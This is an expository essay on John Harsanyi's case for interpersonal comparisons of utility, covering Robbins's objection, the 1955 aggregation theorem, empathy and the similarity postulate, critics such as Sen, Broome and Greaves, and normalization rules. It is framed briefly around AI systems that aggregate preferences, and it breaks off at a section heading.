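# John Harsanyi on comparing utilities between people, and what it means for AI systems that aggregate preferences

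## Why utilities could not simply be added, 1932 to 1955

John Harsanyi (1920–2000) was a Hungarian-born economist who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for his work on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He also wrote about ethics for most of his career, mainly to defend utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best policy produces the greatest total or average welfare. To defend it, he needed a way to compare one person's gain with another's, and many economists of the previous generation had concluded that science could not provide one. Anyone who wants to merge many people's preferences into a single ranking faces the same problem, including developers who train one AI system on the judgements of many users.

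Harsanyi's two interests were more closely related than they appear. In *The Homeless Observer* (2010), Fontaine follows Harsanyi's work from 1950 to 1964 and finds that its emphasis shifted from what a social scientist can know about people to what people can know about each other.

### Robbins's objection

Most English economists around 1930 accepted a simple argument for redistribution. The more a person has of something, including income, the less that person values one more unit of it. A pound therefore means less to a rich man than to a poor one, so transferring it to the poor man raises total utility, provided the transfer does not noticeably reduce production.

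Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics thought the argument went wrong when it moved from one person to two. In *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he argued that the economics of exchange assumes only that each person can rank alternatives. I can rank a sixpenny loaf against other uses of sixpence, and an economist can compare my ranking with the baker's. But the theory doesn't require anyone to compare the satisfaction I get from the bread with the satisfaction the baker gets from the sixpence.

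Robbins's case rests on which disagreements evidence could settle. Suppose two economists disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices. They can ask A or watch what A does. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking does not help, since A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction and neither can look into the other's mind. A blood test would measure their blood, not their satisfaction. Robbins concluded that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people."

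Robbins knew that people compare each other's satisfaction every day, and he regarded these comparisons as conventions. For tax purposes, Western democracies assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. A visitor from another civilisation might insist that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins wrote that we could call this visitor hateful but could not show that he was wrong.

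Robbins's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. He said that defenders of redistribution had to argue from general convenience or ultimate values and could not claim the authority of economics, but he did not say that redistribution was a mistake. He added that even proving a change would increase total utility would not show that anyone ought to make it. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment reprinted in 1997, he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender", though they were large for economics itself. By his own account, economics had to give up the whole part of public finance that dealt in "social utility", along with any purely economic proof that a graduated income tax does less harm than a poll tax.

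### Numbers from lotteries

If economists could observe only rankings, they had no quantities to add, even for a single person. They could learn from a ranking which option someone preferred, but not by how much. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to infer these differences from people's choices under risk.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the method with fruit in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, with strawberries in between. They assign the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut 0. The person then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a lottery that gives a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. The strawberry's utility is the value of s at which the person is indifferent between the two. If s is 0.5, the strawberry is halfway up the scale.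 If the person would give up the strawberry for even a slim chance of a banana, its utility is close to the coconut's.

The construction works for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms. The person can rank any two prospects. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. Mixing the same third prospect into two others, with the same probability, doesn't change which of the two they prefer. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Under these axioms, the utility of a lottery equals its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Suppose a strawberry has utility 0.5 and an apple 0.3. If we replace each fruit with the banana–coconut lottery the person finds equally good, an even chance of the strawberry or the apple becomes a 40% chance of a banana. The mixed lottery therefore has utility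 0.4, the average of the two.

Instead of 0 and 1, someone could just as well give the coconut 20 and the banana 60. The strawberry then moves to 40, the apple to 32 and the lottery to 36, which is still the average of the other two. Every old number u has become 40u + 20. This is a positive affine transformation, which replaces u with au + b, where a is positive. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the general result that all these transformations, and no others, preserve the expected-utility form. The person's choices therefore don't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is.

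The choice of utility scale matters little when comparing one person's own gains. If the step from coconut to strawberry equals the step from strawberry to banana on one scale, the two steps are equal on every scale. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an entry in the 2008 *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Harsanyi points out that such comparisons have a meaning in behaviour. Saying that a person gains more from moving from A to A′ than from B to B′ means that the person prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A.

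The economist Amartya Sen pressed Harsanyi hard on the separate question of whether this gain is a gain in *welfare*. Suppose that nothing, $500 and $1,000 have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 for some cautious person. The first $500 seems to matter more than the second, 0.6 against 0.4. Now cube every utility, including those of lotteries. The new numbers still rank every prospect correctly, though a lottery's utility is no longer the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. But the second $500 now seems to matter far more than the first, 0.784 against 0.216. The original figures may reflect only a dislike of risk. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position that seems right. They hold that the critics have shown only that these utilities *might* fail to measure welfare, not that they do, and that extra axioms can supply the missing link between the two.

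Even if the numbers do measure welfare, the problem of comparing them between people remains. Each person's choices among lotteries show only how that person's outcomes compare with each other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves noted that they had found no basis for comparing different people's utilities.

### Levels and differences

Harsanyi's entry distinguishes between comparing levels of utility, to determine who is better off, and comparing differences in utility, to determine who gains more from a change. His example of the second is deciding which friend should get a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. The giver wants to know who would enjoy it most, and need not know whose life is going better.

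A utilitarian sum needs only differences. When a policy replaces one situation with another, the total changes by the sum of everybody's gains and losses, and the points from which people count their utilities drop out. The units do not. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a rule with the opposite requirement, the maximin principle, which judges a society by how its worst-off members fare. In its utility version this needs levels, since someone has to identify the worst-off, and it has no use for the size of anyone's gain. (Rawls later identified the worst-off by their share of "primary goods" instead.)

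Someone who accepts lottery-based utilities and thinks it possible to say when two people are equally well off cannot easily reject comparisons of their gains. Suppose Ann in situation A is as well off as Bob in B, and Ann in the better situation A′ is as well off as Bob in B′. Then Ann's gain from A to A′ equals Bob's gain from B to B′. If the gain measures 20 on Ann's scale and 5 on Bob's, one of Bob's units is worth four of Ann's. Matching their levels at two points is therefore enough to convert every difference in Bob's utility into Ann's units, as the utilitarian sum requires.

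### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's first route from lotteries to ethics took up a few lines of a short note, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). Mongin and Pivato reconstruct the thought like this. A poor man who recommends a distribution of income that favours the poor may be impartial, or he may be looking after himself, and outsiders cannot tell which. Take away his knowledge of where he stands, and the suspicion goes. Harsanyi modelled this ignorance as a lottery in which the observer has the same chance, 1/n, of turning out to be any of the n members of society. A rational person facing a lottery maximizes expected utility, which here is

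W = (U₁ + U₂ + ... + Uₙ) / n,

the mean of all utilities. This is the equiprobability model.

Rawls later started from nearly the same situation, which he called the "veil of ignorance", but reached a different rule, maximin, because he refused to assign probabilities to ending up in each person's position. Suppose three people have utilities of 9, 6 and 3 under one system and 5, 5 and 4 under another. Harsanyi's observer picks the first because its mean is 6, against about 4.7 for the second. Under maximin, the second is better because its worst-off member has 4 instead of 3.

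Harsanyi thought that equal weights needed no separate justification. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* highlights his remark that the mean follows "without any additional ethical postulates", since an observer with an equal chance of being anyone would be miscalculating if they counted some people for more than others. That is true if the observer can already place Ann's life and Bob's life on one scale. In the mature version of the model, the observer imagines having both Ann's position and her preferences, and ranks situations within her life just as she does. This fixes the ranking within each life but leaves the observer to set the exchange rate between lives. Mongin and Pivato show that the formula alone does little to determine that rate, because anyone can rescale Bob's utility function without changing the choices it represents, and adjust his weight to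 compensate.

Harsanyi acknowledged that the conclusion makes sense only if adding different people's utilities is legitimate, that is, if comparing those utilities is meaningful.

### The theorem of 1955

Two years later, Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, added an argument that involves no imagined change of places. He later described its philosophical assumptions as "almost trivial". In his mature statement there are three:

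1. Individual rationality: every person's preferences satisfy the axioms for choice under risk.
2. Rationality of the moral preference: so do the preferences of whoever is judging on behalf of society.
3. Pareto: if at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the judge prefers A to B.

From these it follows that the judge's preferences have the form

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + ... + aₙUₙ, with every weight a positive.

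The result, called the aggregation theorem, is surprising at first because none of the axioms involves addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the addition comes from. Suppose Ann's and Bob's utilities each run from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana, and the judge's run from 0 for both getting coconuts to 1 for both getting bananas. Let x be the judge's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each is therefore indifferent between the tosses, so by Pareto the judge is too.

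The first toss is worth half of x. The second is worth half of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". As long as Bob has a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's fate varies and the judge must follow her preferences. So the first of these outcomes is worth Ann's utility for an apple times w, where w is the value the judge puts on a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. The second is worth Bob's utility for a strawberry times v, the value of the reverse arrangement. Equate the two tosses, double both sides, and

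x = w × (Ann's utility) + v × (Bob's utility).

The judge chooses the weights w and v. They must add up to 1 because giving both people bananas has value 1. Beyond that, the axioms require only that both weights be positive. A judge who sets w at 0.9 and v at 0.1 satisfies all three axioms, and so does one who sets both at 0.5.

To get from here to utilitarianism, Harsanyi added a fourth axiom, symmetry, which requires W to treat all the individual utilities alike, so that swapping Ann's number with Bob's leaves W unchanged. The weights then have to be equal. But the units of utility are arbitrary, so equal weights don't ensure fairness unless something else has fixed the units first. The judge who favours Ann nine to one can multiply Ann's utilities by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, add them with equal weights, and reach the same verdicts as before. Mongin and Pivato call this way of getting equal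 weights trivial.

Two people and two options are enough to show the damage. Let a town choose between a park and a library, with invented utilities:

| | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 |
| Equal-weight sum | 4 | 3 |
| Bob, multiplied by ten | 10 | 20 |
| New equal-weight sum | 13 | 21 |
| Sum with Bob's weight cut to a tenth | 4 | 3 |

With equal weights, the park wins before Bob's utilities are multiplied by ten and the library wins afterwards, although nothing about Bob has changed. He makes the same choices, between lotteries as well as between certainties, so the town could not work out from his behaviour which row to use. To keep the original result, it would have to cut Bob's weight to a tenth. When Robbins's visitor claims ten times the satisfaction, he is in effect asking the town to use the fourth row.

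Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, reports Sen's demand that an axiomatic case for utilitarianism determine the weights independently of the utility functions being added. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem does not do this. Mongin meets the demand as stated with a version that applies one rule, with one set of weights, to every possible collection of utility functions. But multiplying Bob's utilities by ten can change the ranking that such a rule produces, so using the rule assumes that the size of his unit is meaningful, and someone still has to find out what that size is.

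According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi already recognised in 1955 that the weights shift with the choice of utility functions, and that each observer would arrive at a personal weighting. They regret that he later gave up this insight and chose utility functions that made the weights equal, which no assumption of the theorem justifies. He still accepted that two impartial judges may disagree about policy if they disagree about the conversion ratios. The theorem proves that weights exist but does not determine their values. Later theorists proposed normalization, which rescales everyone's utilities to a common standard before adding them. Harsanyi looked for the ratios in what he took to be a psychology common to all people.

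## Harsanyi's defence from empathy and shared psychology, 1955 to 1997

Harsanyi published his first full answer to Robbins in the same 1955 paper as the aggregation theorem. He asked what evidence people use when they compare each other's satisfactions, as they do all the time. He found two kinds, the choices a person makes and the signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction the person gives, in words or otherwise. Both are fairly easy to use for comparing one person's satisfaction in different situations. Harsanyi thought that using them to compare two people raised two separate problems, only one of them serious.

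### Two problems and two remedies

He called the less serious one the "metaphysical problem". Two people might make the same choices in every situation and show the same signs of pleasure and displeasure, yet one of them might feel everything more intensely, and no observation could rule this out. Harsanyi replied that when two things behave alike in every observable respect, it is bad scientific method to suppose a hidden difference between them.

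The "psychological difficulty" is that real people do not choose and react alike. If Ann prefers X to Y while Bob prefers Y to X, Ann may get more satisfaction from X than Bob does, or less from Y, or both. If Bob cheers louder than Ann at a concert, he may be enjoying it more, or he may just express his enjoyment more loudly.

Harsanyi saw two ways to make progress. The first relies on people who have changed their habits or moved from one social group to another, and so can compare both lives directly. But nobody can change every inborn trait, and people who move to a new group rarely take on all its attitudes. The second, which we use in everyday life, is to look for the psychological difference behind a disagreement and use what we know of human nature to judge how it affects each person's satisfaction. Suppose one worker offers more hours than another at the same wage. If he is much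 stronger and their needs are similar, we infer that the work is less of a strain for him. If they are equally strong but he has more children to feed, we infer that the money means more to him.

Harsanyi admitted that both methods leave wide margins of error, which grow as people become less alike. He still concluded that comparisons of utility are "factual propositions" that people reach by inductive reasoning, not value judgements. This contradicts Robbins. If the members of the visitor's caste choose and react just as other people do, then on Harsanyi's view the claim that they get ten times the satisfaction is a groundless factual hypothesis, and we can reject it like any other.

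The example of the two workers shows that evidence can bear on comparisons more than Robbins allowed. But inferring that the stronger man finds the work easier assumes that both men would find the same effort equally unpleasant if they were equally strong. Harsanyi later called this kind of assumption the similarity postulate.

### The similarity postulate

In his 1977 essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi described the basic operation in comparing utilities as imaginative empathy. An observer imagines being in another person's position, with that person's tastes, education, social background, values and psychological make-up, and asks how much satisfaction each alternative would then bring.

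Harsanyi's observer must imagine having each person's tastes as well as their position. In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) finds this requirement in a 1955 footnote and uses it to distinguish Harsanyi from the economist William Vickrey, who had sketched a similar observer in 1945. Vickrey's observer does not know what income he will have but judges every income by his own preferences. Harsanyi's observer must also give up his own preferences, which seems closer to what we expect of an impartial judge.

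Empathy of this kind relies on what Harsanyi called the similarity postulate. This is the assumption that other people's basic psychological reactions to a situation will be much the same as one's own, after "proper allowances" for differences in taste, education and so on. He warned that the postulate is easy to misuse. For example, someone who hates seafood may judge a fish lover's dinner by their own disgust. Few sensible people would make so crude a mistake, but Harsanyi thought they often make subtler ones of the same type.

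Harsanyi claimed only that people have to compare utilities between people, not that they do it well. In his example, a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, and someone must decide who needs it most. Philosophical doubts about the comparison are no reason to let everyone go hungry. That is true, but it doesn't answer Robbins, who had attributed such comparisons to convention. Harsanyi still needed a reason to think that the comparisons could be correct.

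### From other minds to amounts of satisfaction

Harsanyi conceded that no observation could test the similarity postulate directly, since nobody has access to another person's feelings. He began his defence by arguing that science also depends on untestable principles. Any set of facts is consistent with infinitely many hypotheses, and scientists choose among them by criteria that no experiment establishes, such as simplicity or a preference for the least arbitrary hypothesis. Harsanyi had already used these criteria against the "metaphysical problem", and he now applied them to any hidden difference in feeling supposed to remain after an observer has properly allowed for differences in behaviour.

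He then argued that his opponents already accept the postulate. A world in which one person is conscious and everybody else is a mindless robot would look exactly like ours. We dismiss this possibility because people are so similar that it would be absurd to suppose they differ so deeply. Harsanyi wrote that anyone who accepts this reasoning cannot consistently grant that other people enjoy a good dinner but refuse to say that they enjoy it about as much as we do, after allowing for differences in taste, appetite, health and so on. He blamed this refusal on the early logical positivists, philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s who wanted to base all knowledge strictly on experience and who, in his view, had underrated the role of such principles in science.

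The argument works well for people who are alike. Saying how much Bob feels is a stronger claim than saying that he feels something, but if Bob resembles Ann in every observable way, it would be arbitrary to assume that he feels more or less than she does.

It works less well for people who differ, because the comparison then depends mostly on the "proper allowances". Suppose Ann lives for food and Bob hardly notices what he eats. We might assume that they have the same total capacity for satisfaction, in which case Bob gets more than Ann from everything else. Or we might assume that they respond alike to everything else, in which case Ann gets more satisfaction overall. Each assumption keeps one similarity and gives up another, and both fit everything that Ann and Bob do. Neither is obviously simpler, so we can't dismiss either as easily as the robot hypothesis.

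Harsanyi's 1955 methods offer some help here. People who have lost their sense of smell could report whether their other pleasures grew to compensate, and their reports would be evidence for or against the idea of a fixed capacity. But to apply those reports to Ann and Bob, we must assume that a change within one person's life is a guide to a difference between two people. I doubt that such evidence could narrow the choice to a single answer, though it could make some answers look implausible.

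Gandjour's *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (2024) calls Harsanyi's defence pragmatic and contrasts it with a more ambitious one by the philosopher Mauro Rossi. Rossi holds that we could not interpret other people's behaviour unless we assumed that they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. Assuming similarity would then be necessary for understanding anyone, and not just the simplest hypothesis. Gandjour points out that Rossi's argument still covers only people in the same circumstances, whereas a utilitarian has to weigh Ann's gain in one situation against Bob's loss in another.

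### True preferences and malicious ones

In his 1977 essay, Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian should count only people's true preferences, not all the manifest preferences they reveal by their choices. A person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. A utilitarian can therefore say that someone wants something bad for them while still treating that person's own preferences as the final standard, a principle Harsanyi called preference autonomy.

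Harsanyi also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even though people might still hold them if fully informed. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else.

Both restrictions are sensible, but they complicate his claim that comparisons are factual. An observer must estimate how strongly Bob would want something if he were better informed, and nobody can watch Bob make that choice. The ban on malice is a moral judgement about which utilities to include in the sum, even if comparisons among the rest are factual. Harsanyi admitted that he had no general theory of which interests are legitimate, and said that developing one would be a major step forward.

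### One function for everybody

Harsanyi's dictionary entry puts the whole approach into one formula. If everyone had the same utility function, comparing people would be easy, because Ann could work out Bob's utility in some position by asking what hers would be in a similar one. People's utility functions differ, but the differences have causes. Let Aᵢ stand for the resources, economic and otherwise, that person i has in situation A, and let Rᵢ be a list of the personal characteristics that explain i's tastes, which come from genes, education and experience. Then

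Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ).

The extended utility function, V, represents the psychological laws that turn a position and a set of characteristics into a level of utility. V is the same for everybody because Rᵢ already contains everything that makes one person's utility function differ from another's. The fish-eater and the person who loathes fish have different entries in R, so the same V gives a high utility when the first eats fish for dinner and a low one when the second does.

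Harsanyi credited the basic idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had discussed judgements of the form "situation x is better for this person than situation y is for that one" and called them "extended sympathy".

Nobody knows the form of V, so observers have to use their own estimates, and Harsanyi expected large errors when they judge people from a very different culture. He insisted that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. He also described a case in which the method might fail altogether. A group of people say they get intense pleasure from some esoteric abstract art, which does not move the observer despite every effort to understand it. The observer may have no way to tell whether they are enjoying it greatly or deceiving themselves. Harsanyi answered that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. That may understate the problem, since governments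 do decide how much to spend on the arts and on religious sites, but he was surely right that hunger and illness are easier to judge.

The formula suggests working from the outside, by finding out someone's characteristics and applying the laws to calculate the result, whereas empathy works from the inside. Gandjour connects the two methods with a dispute over how people understand each other's minds. According to "theory" accounts, we apply a rough set of causal laws about behaviour. According to "simulation" accounts, we pretend to have the other person's beliefs and desires and see where they lead. In 1997, Harsanyi said he preferred a first-person approach, in which observers imagine themselves in the other person's place, to a third-person approach, in which they judge from outside. This continues the shift that Fontaine found in Harsanyi's earlier work, and it makes sense given how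 little he thought we know about V. But the defence then depends on how far observers can imagine themselves in another person's place.

### Imagining being someone else

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, argues that imagining oneself in another person's place cannot go far enough, because some traits that affect how well a life goes are ones the observer could not acquire without becoming a different person. Gandjour reports Adler's example of an observer, born in 1980, who has to rank a life in the first century BC against one in the sixteenth century AD. If being born around 1980 is essential to who she is, she could not have led either life, and the question "what would it be like if I were him?" has no answer.

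Adler replaces empathy with sympathy, meaning care and concern. The observer asks which outcome she would want for the other person, for that person's sake, without having to imagine being that person. She may take the person's preferences into account without treating them as decisive. She might therefore rank a hermit's life low even though the hermit, fully informed, wants no other. That ranking would violate Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy. Adler also expects sympathetic observers to disagree, so he derives comparisons from many observers' rankings instead of a single shared one.

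But sympathy may not be necessary. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) accept that one person cannot be identical to another but deny that this makes the preference incoherent. They borrow the philosopher David Lewis's case of a madman called Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume. Since he may know that *Heimson* is not Hume, his delusion is a belief about his own place in the world, not a belief in that impossible identity. Preferences can have the same structure. When Makena would rather be herself eating meat than be Laurence eating fish, she is ranking two pairs, each made up of a possible world and a person in it. She can do this without forgetting who she is, just as a sick person can prefer being well without forgetting that they are sick.

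They also object to Adler's substitute. As they read him, an observer who "prefers" Makena's life to Laurence's is judging that Makena is better off. The observer's attitude would then already contain a comparison of well-being, so it could not be what makes the comparison true. I find both points convincing. They show that a preference about being someone else makes sense, but not that the observer who has it knows much about the other person's life.

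### Whether everyone would rank lives alike

If such preferences make sense, they allow an observer to compare Ann's gains with Bob's. Suppose the observer gives 0 to being Ann in a bad job and 10 to being Ann in a good one. If the observer is indifferent between being Bob in a bad job and having a 30% chance of being Ann in the good job and a 70% chance of being Ann in the bad one, Bob's bad job gets a 3. If being Bob in a good job is worth the same to the observer as an 80% chance of Ann's good job and a 20% chance of her bad one, it gets an 8. Moving from the bad job to the good one is then worth 10 to Ann and 5 to Bob. Both figures are on the same scale because they come from one person's choices among lotteries.

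But a second observer might say 10% and 95%. Harsanyi thought fully informed observers would agree, because he took V to be the same for everyone. Mongin finds that Harsanyi's framework contains no adequate defence of this uniformity. Without that uniformity, each observer has only a personal weighting.

In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) explains why this argument fails. Harsanyi reasoned that if two people rank lives differently, something must have caused the difference, and that once the description of the lives includes that cause, they have nothing left to disagree about. Broome replies that the cause still influences the person doing the ranking. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because he cares about adding to knowledge. He expects the adviser to have the opposite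 preference. Each knows that the other's values have causes but still ranks the two lives by their own values.

The mathematics leads to the same conclusion. Broome imagines someone whose taste for comfort c over excitement e grows with age t:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Dividing by t/100 gives a second formula:

U′ = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At any given age, the two formulas rank every combination of comfort and excitement in the same order, so they describe the same preferences and the same effect of age on them. But with 100 units of comfort, 10 of excitement and logarithms to base ten, U rises from 1.2 to 1.5 between the ages of 20 and 50, while U′ falls from 6 to 3. We can't infer from either change whether the person likes getting older, because the formulas treat age as a cause of preferences and contain no information about whether the person prefers one age to another.

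The point about age also applies to the characteristics R in Harsanyi's function. Even if a psychologist could use V to predict every choice anyone would ever make, including choices between lotteries, multiplying V by ten for people with Bob's characteristics would leave those predictions unchanged. The extended utility function therefore leaves the size of Bob's unit of utility as undetermined as it was in the choice between the park and the library.

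Broome considers another argument for agreement, which he also finds in Harsanyi and Arrow. If I had all of Bob's characteristics, nothing of me would remain, so how good that life would be for me is how good it is for Bob, and the answer must be the same whoever asks. Broome accepts this step but rejects the further premise the argument needs, that rational, informed people always prefer the better life. Lives contain different kinds of good, and he doubts that any objective scale ranks every quantity of knowledge against every quantity of luxury. He is sure that some comparisons between people are possible, but thinks they must rest on something other than preferences.

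Greaves and Lederman agree that observers' rankings will differ, and they show that a theory that combines those rankings can fail badly. Suppose Ann and Bob would each rather live in the city than in the country. Suppose also that everyone, including both of them, would rather be Ann in the country than Bob in the city, and would rather be Bob in the country than Ann in the city. If we respect people's preferences about their own lives and unanimous preferences between lives, the ranking is circular, because Ann in the city is better off than Ann in the country, who is better off than Bob in the city, who is better off than Bob in the country, who is better off than Ann in the city.

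Harsanyi's principle of acceptance rules this out, because it requires observers to rank Bob's possible lives as Bob does, and Ann in this example does not. The principle is attractive as moral advice, but Greaves and Lederman argue that people can be informed and rational by ordinary standards without following it. Even observers who follow it may disagree about how Ann's lives compare with Bob's. In a companion paper, Greaves and Lederman find that combining such rankings leads to a problem like Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of plausible conditions. They recommend giving up the condition that the combined ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two.

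Harsanyi could avoid much of this by reading V as a law about how much satisfaction people feel, instead of a ranking that observers share. Causes belong in such a law, since a person's characteristics may well determine how much they enjoy something, whatever anyone else thinks of that life. Greaves and Lederman note that he sometimes wrote as if he meant this, particularly in the 1977 essay. Mongin examines a version that starts from judgements of utility instead of preferences, and finds that it gives every observer the same formula, though not one with equal weights. He adds that anyone who accepts this version would do better to argue for utilitarianism directly, without the imaginary observer. Harsanyi would also have had to give up a view he valued, since in the 1977 essay he rejects the hedonism of the nineteenth-century utilitarians as outdated psychology, and explains the satisfaction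 people get from a good dinner as the personal importance they attach to it.

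## How to set the weights, from Harsanyi's critics to 2026

In the 1977 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi's observer has to estimate conversion ratios by empathy. A conversion ratio is the number of one person's utility units that equal one unit of another's. The observer then restates everyone's utilities in a single unit and adds them with equal weights.

In the choice between the park and the library, Ann gained 2 units from the park and Bob gained 1 from the library. An observer who thinks one of Bob's units is worth one of Ann's will build the park. An observer who thinks it is worth three will build the library, because Bob's gain is then 3 in Ann's units. Both are impartial and weight people equally, yet they have different social welfare functions. For Harsanyi, they disagree about a fact and at least one is mistaken. But he gave them no reliable way to find out which,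 and several economists and philosophers have since looked for rules that set the ratios between people's units without relying on empathy. Harsanyi's best-known critics raised a more basic objection, to the utilities themselves.

### Whether choices under risk measure welfare

The economist John Weymark took up Sen's doubt that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure welfare. As Karni and Weymark restate the objection, if nonlinear transformations of these utilities represent people's preferences, society's ranking no longer follows a weighted sum, and the aggregation theorem does not support utilitarianism.

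Suppose that a person's welfare is the cube of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Harsanyi's sum of utilities is then a sum of cube roots of welfare. Raising someone's welfare from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total, and so does raising it from 1 to 8, although the second gain is seven times as large. A society that followed this sum would give priority to the badly off. Harsanyi's theorem would still be true, but it would support that view, which is respectable, rather than utilitarianism.

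Harsanyi replied that the risks people take are evidence of what matters to them. Suppose a man pays $5 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000. Because he accepts those odds, Harsanyi inferred that winning must matter at least 1,000 times as much to him as losing $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the price. Perhaps he badly needs a deposit on a car, and could still pay for food and rent if he lost the $5. Harsanyi also imagined someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has kept him out of university. The risk shows how much he wants an education, and Harsanyi saw nothing wrong with giving that desire high social priority.

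These examples are persuasive about comparisons within one life but much weaker about comparisons between lives. The refugee's choice shows how an education compares with the life he would otherwise lead. Someone who wanted an education just as much but had a happier life at home might not take the risk, and we could not tell from their two choices which of them had more to gain from a university place.

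Sen accepted that the numbers help to predict choices under risk but denied that people must mean them when they talk about welfare. He wrote an imaginary conversation in which one speaker complains that he cannot relate the other's welfare numbers to observed behaviour. The other replies that the first speaker's comparisons between people have the same problem, and that both rely on introspection. This is a fair reply, since Harsanyi got his conversion ratios from empathy. Harsanyi accused Sen of proposing a "camouflage operation", in which people would act as utilitarians while refusing to call the utilities welfare.

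Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that this part of the dispute is about words. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. Ordinary usage tells us which of two cubes is bigger but doesn't settle what "twice as big" means. Greaves tentatively suggests that "welfare" was similar before the 1940s. People could often say which life was better for someone, but the word did not fix a single scale for how much better. On this view, Harsanyi gave the word a more precise meaning and then proved a result about welfare in that sense.

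Greaves also gives a reason to prefer Harsanyi's scale to some of its rivals. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come from judgements about which prospects are better for a person, so they have some connection with how much a change matters. A scale that counted the distinguishable states of happiness between two experiences might have no such connection. This shows that Harsanyi did not confuse two quantities, but others can still reject his definition. Greaves also accepts that his theorems support only *weighted* utilitarianism, and she sets aside the problem of choosing the weights.

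Greaves quotes Broome's doubt that we have a clear intuitive concept of how much better one thing is than another. Broome thinks we get such a concept by weighing benefits against each other. Deciding that Ann's benefit should count for more than Bob's is how we compare the two benefits, and it doesn't rely on an earlier measurement. On this view equal weights are automatic, since equal benefits are by definition those that count equally. But a town that has yet to decide between the park and the library cannot make that decision by first measuring each person's gain.

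### Equal range

The rules that dispense with empathy all replace the observer's estimate with a formula. To see how much the formula matters, suppose Ann and Bob must choose among four options, or a lottery over them:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If one of Bob's units is worth k of Ann's, option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0.1 + k, so B beats A when k is greater than 0.9. C is never better than B, and D is never better than any other option.

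The simplest rule scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, then adds each option's scores across people. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived this rule from weakened versions of the axioms in Arrow's impossibility theorem. They chiefly relaxed Arrow's condition that society rank two options without regard to any others, so that the ranking can reflect how strongly people prefer one to the other, which we can judge only by comparing the two with other options. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* derives the same rule from Harsanyi's theorem by adding three axioms about how a planner trades one person's chance of getting a favourite option against another's.

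Ann's and Bob's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so k is 1 and the rule picks B. The rule treats going from the worst option to the best as equally important for everybody. That is a strong assumption if Ann is choosing between good restaurants and Bob between treatments for cancer. It becomes more plausible when the options cover everything that could happen to a person, but one person may still have more at stake in life than another.

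The rule's choice also depends on which options are on the list. Adding an option E, worth 0 to Ann and −1 to Bob, doubles Bob's range and so halves k to 0.5, even though nobody would choose E. B is now worth 0.6, so the rule switches to A and Bob loses his preferred option.

Sen doubted that equal range was even the fairest rule of its kind. One could just as well set the utility of each person's worst option to 0 and scale the rest to add up to 1. In the original example, Ann's utilities add up to 1.1 and Bob's to 2, so k is 0.55 and Sen's alternative picks A.

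### Equal variance

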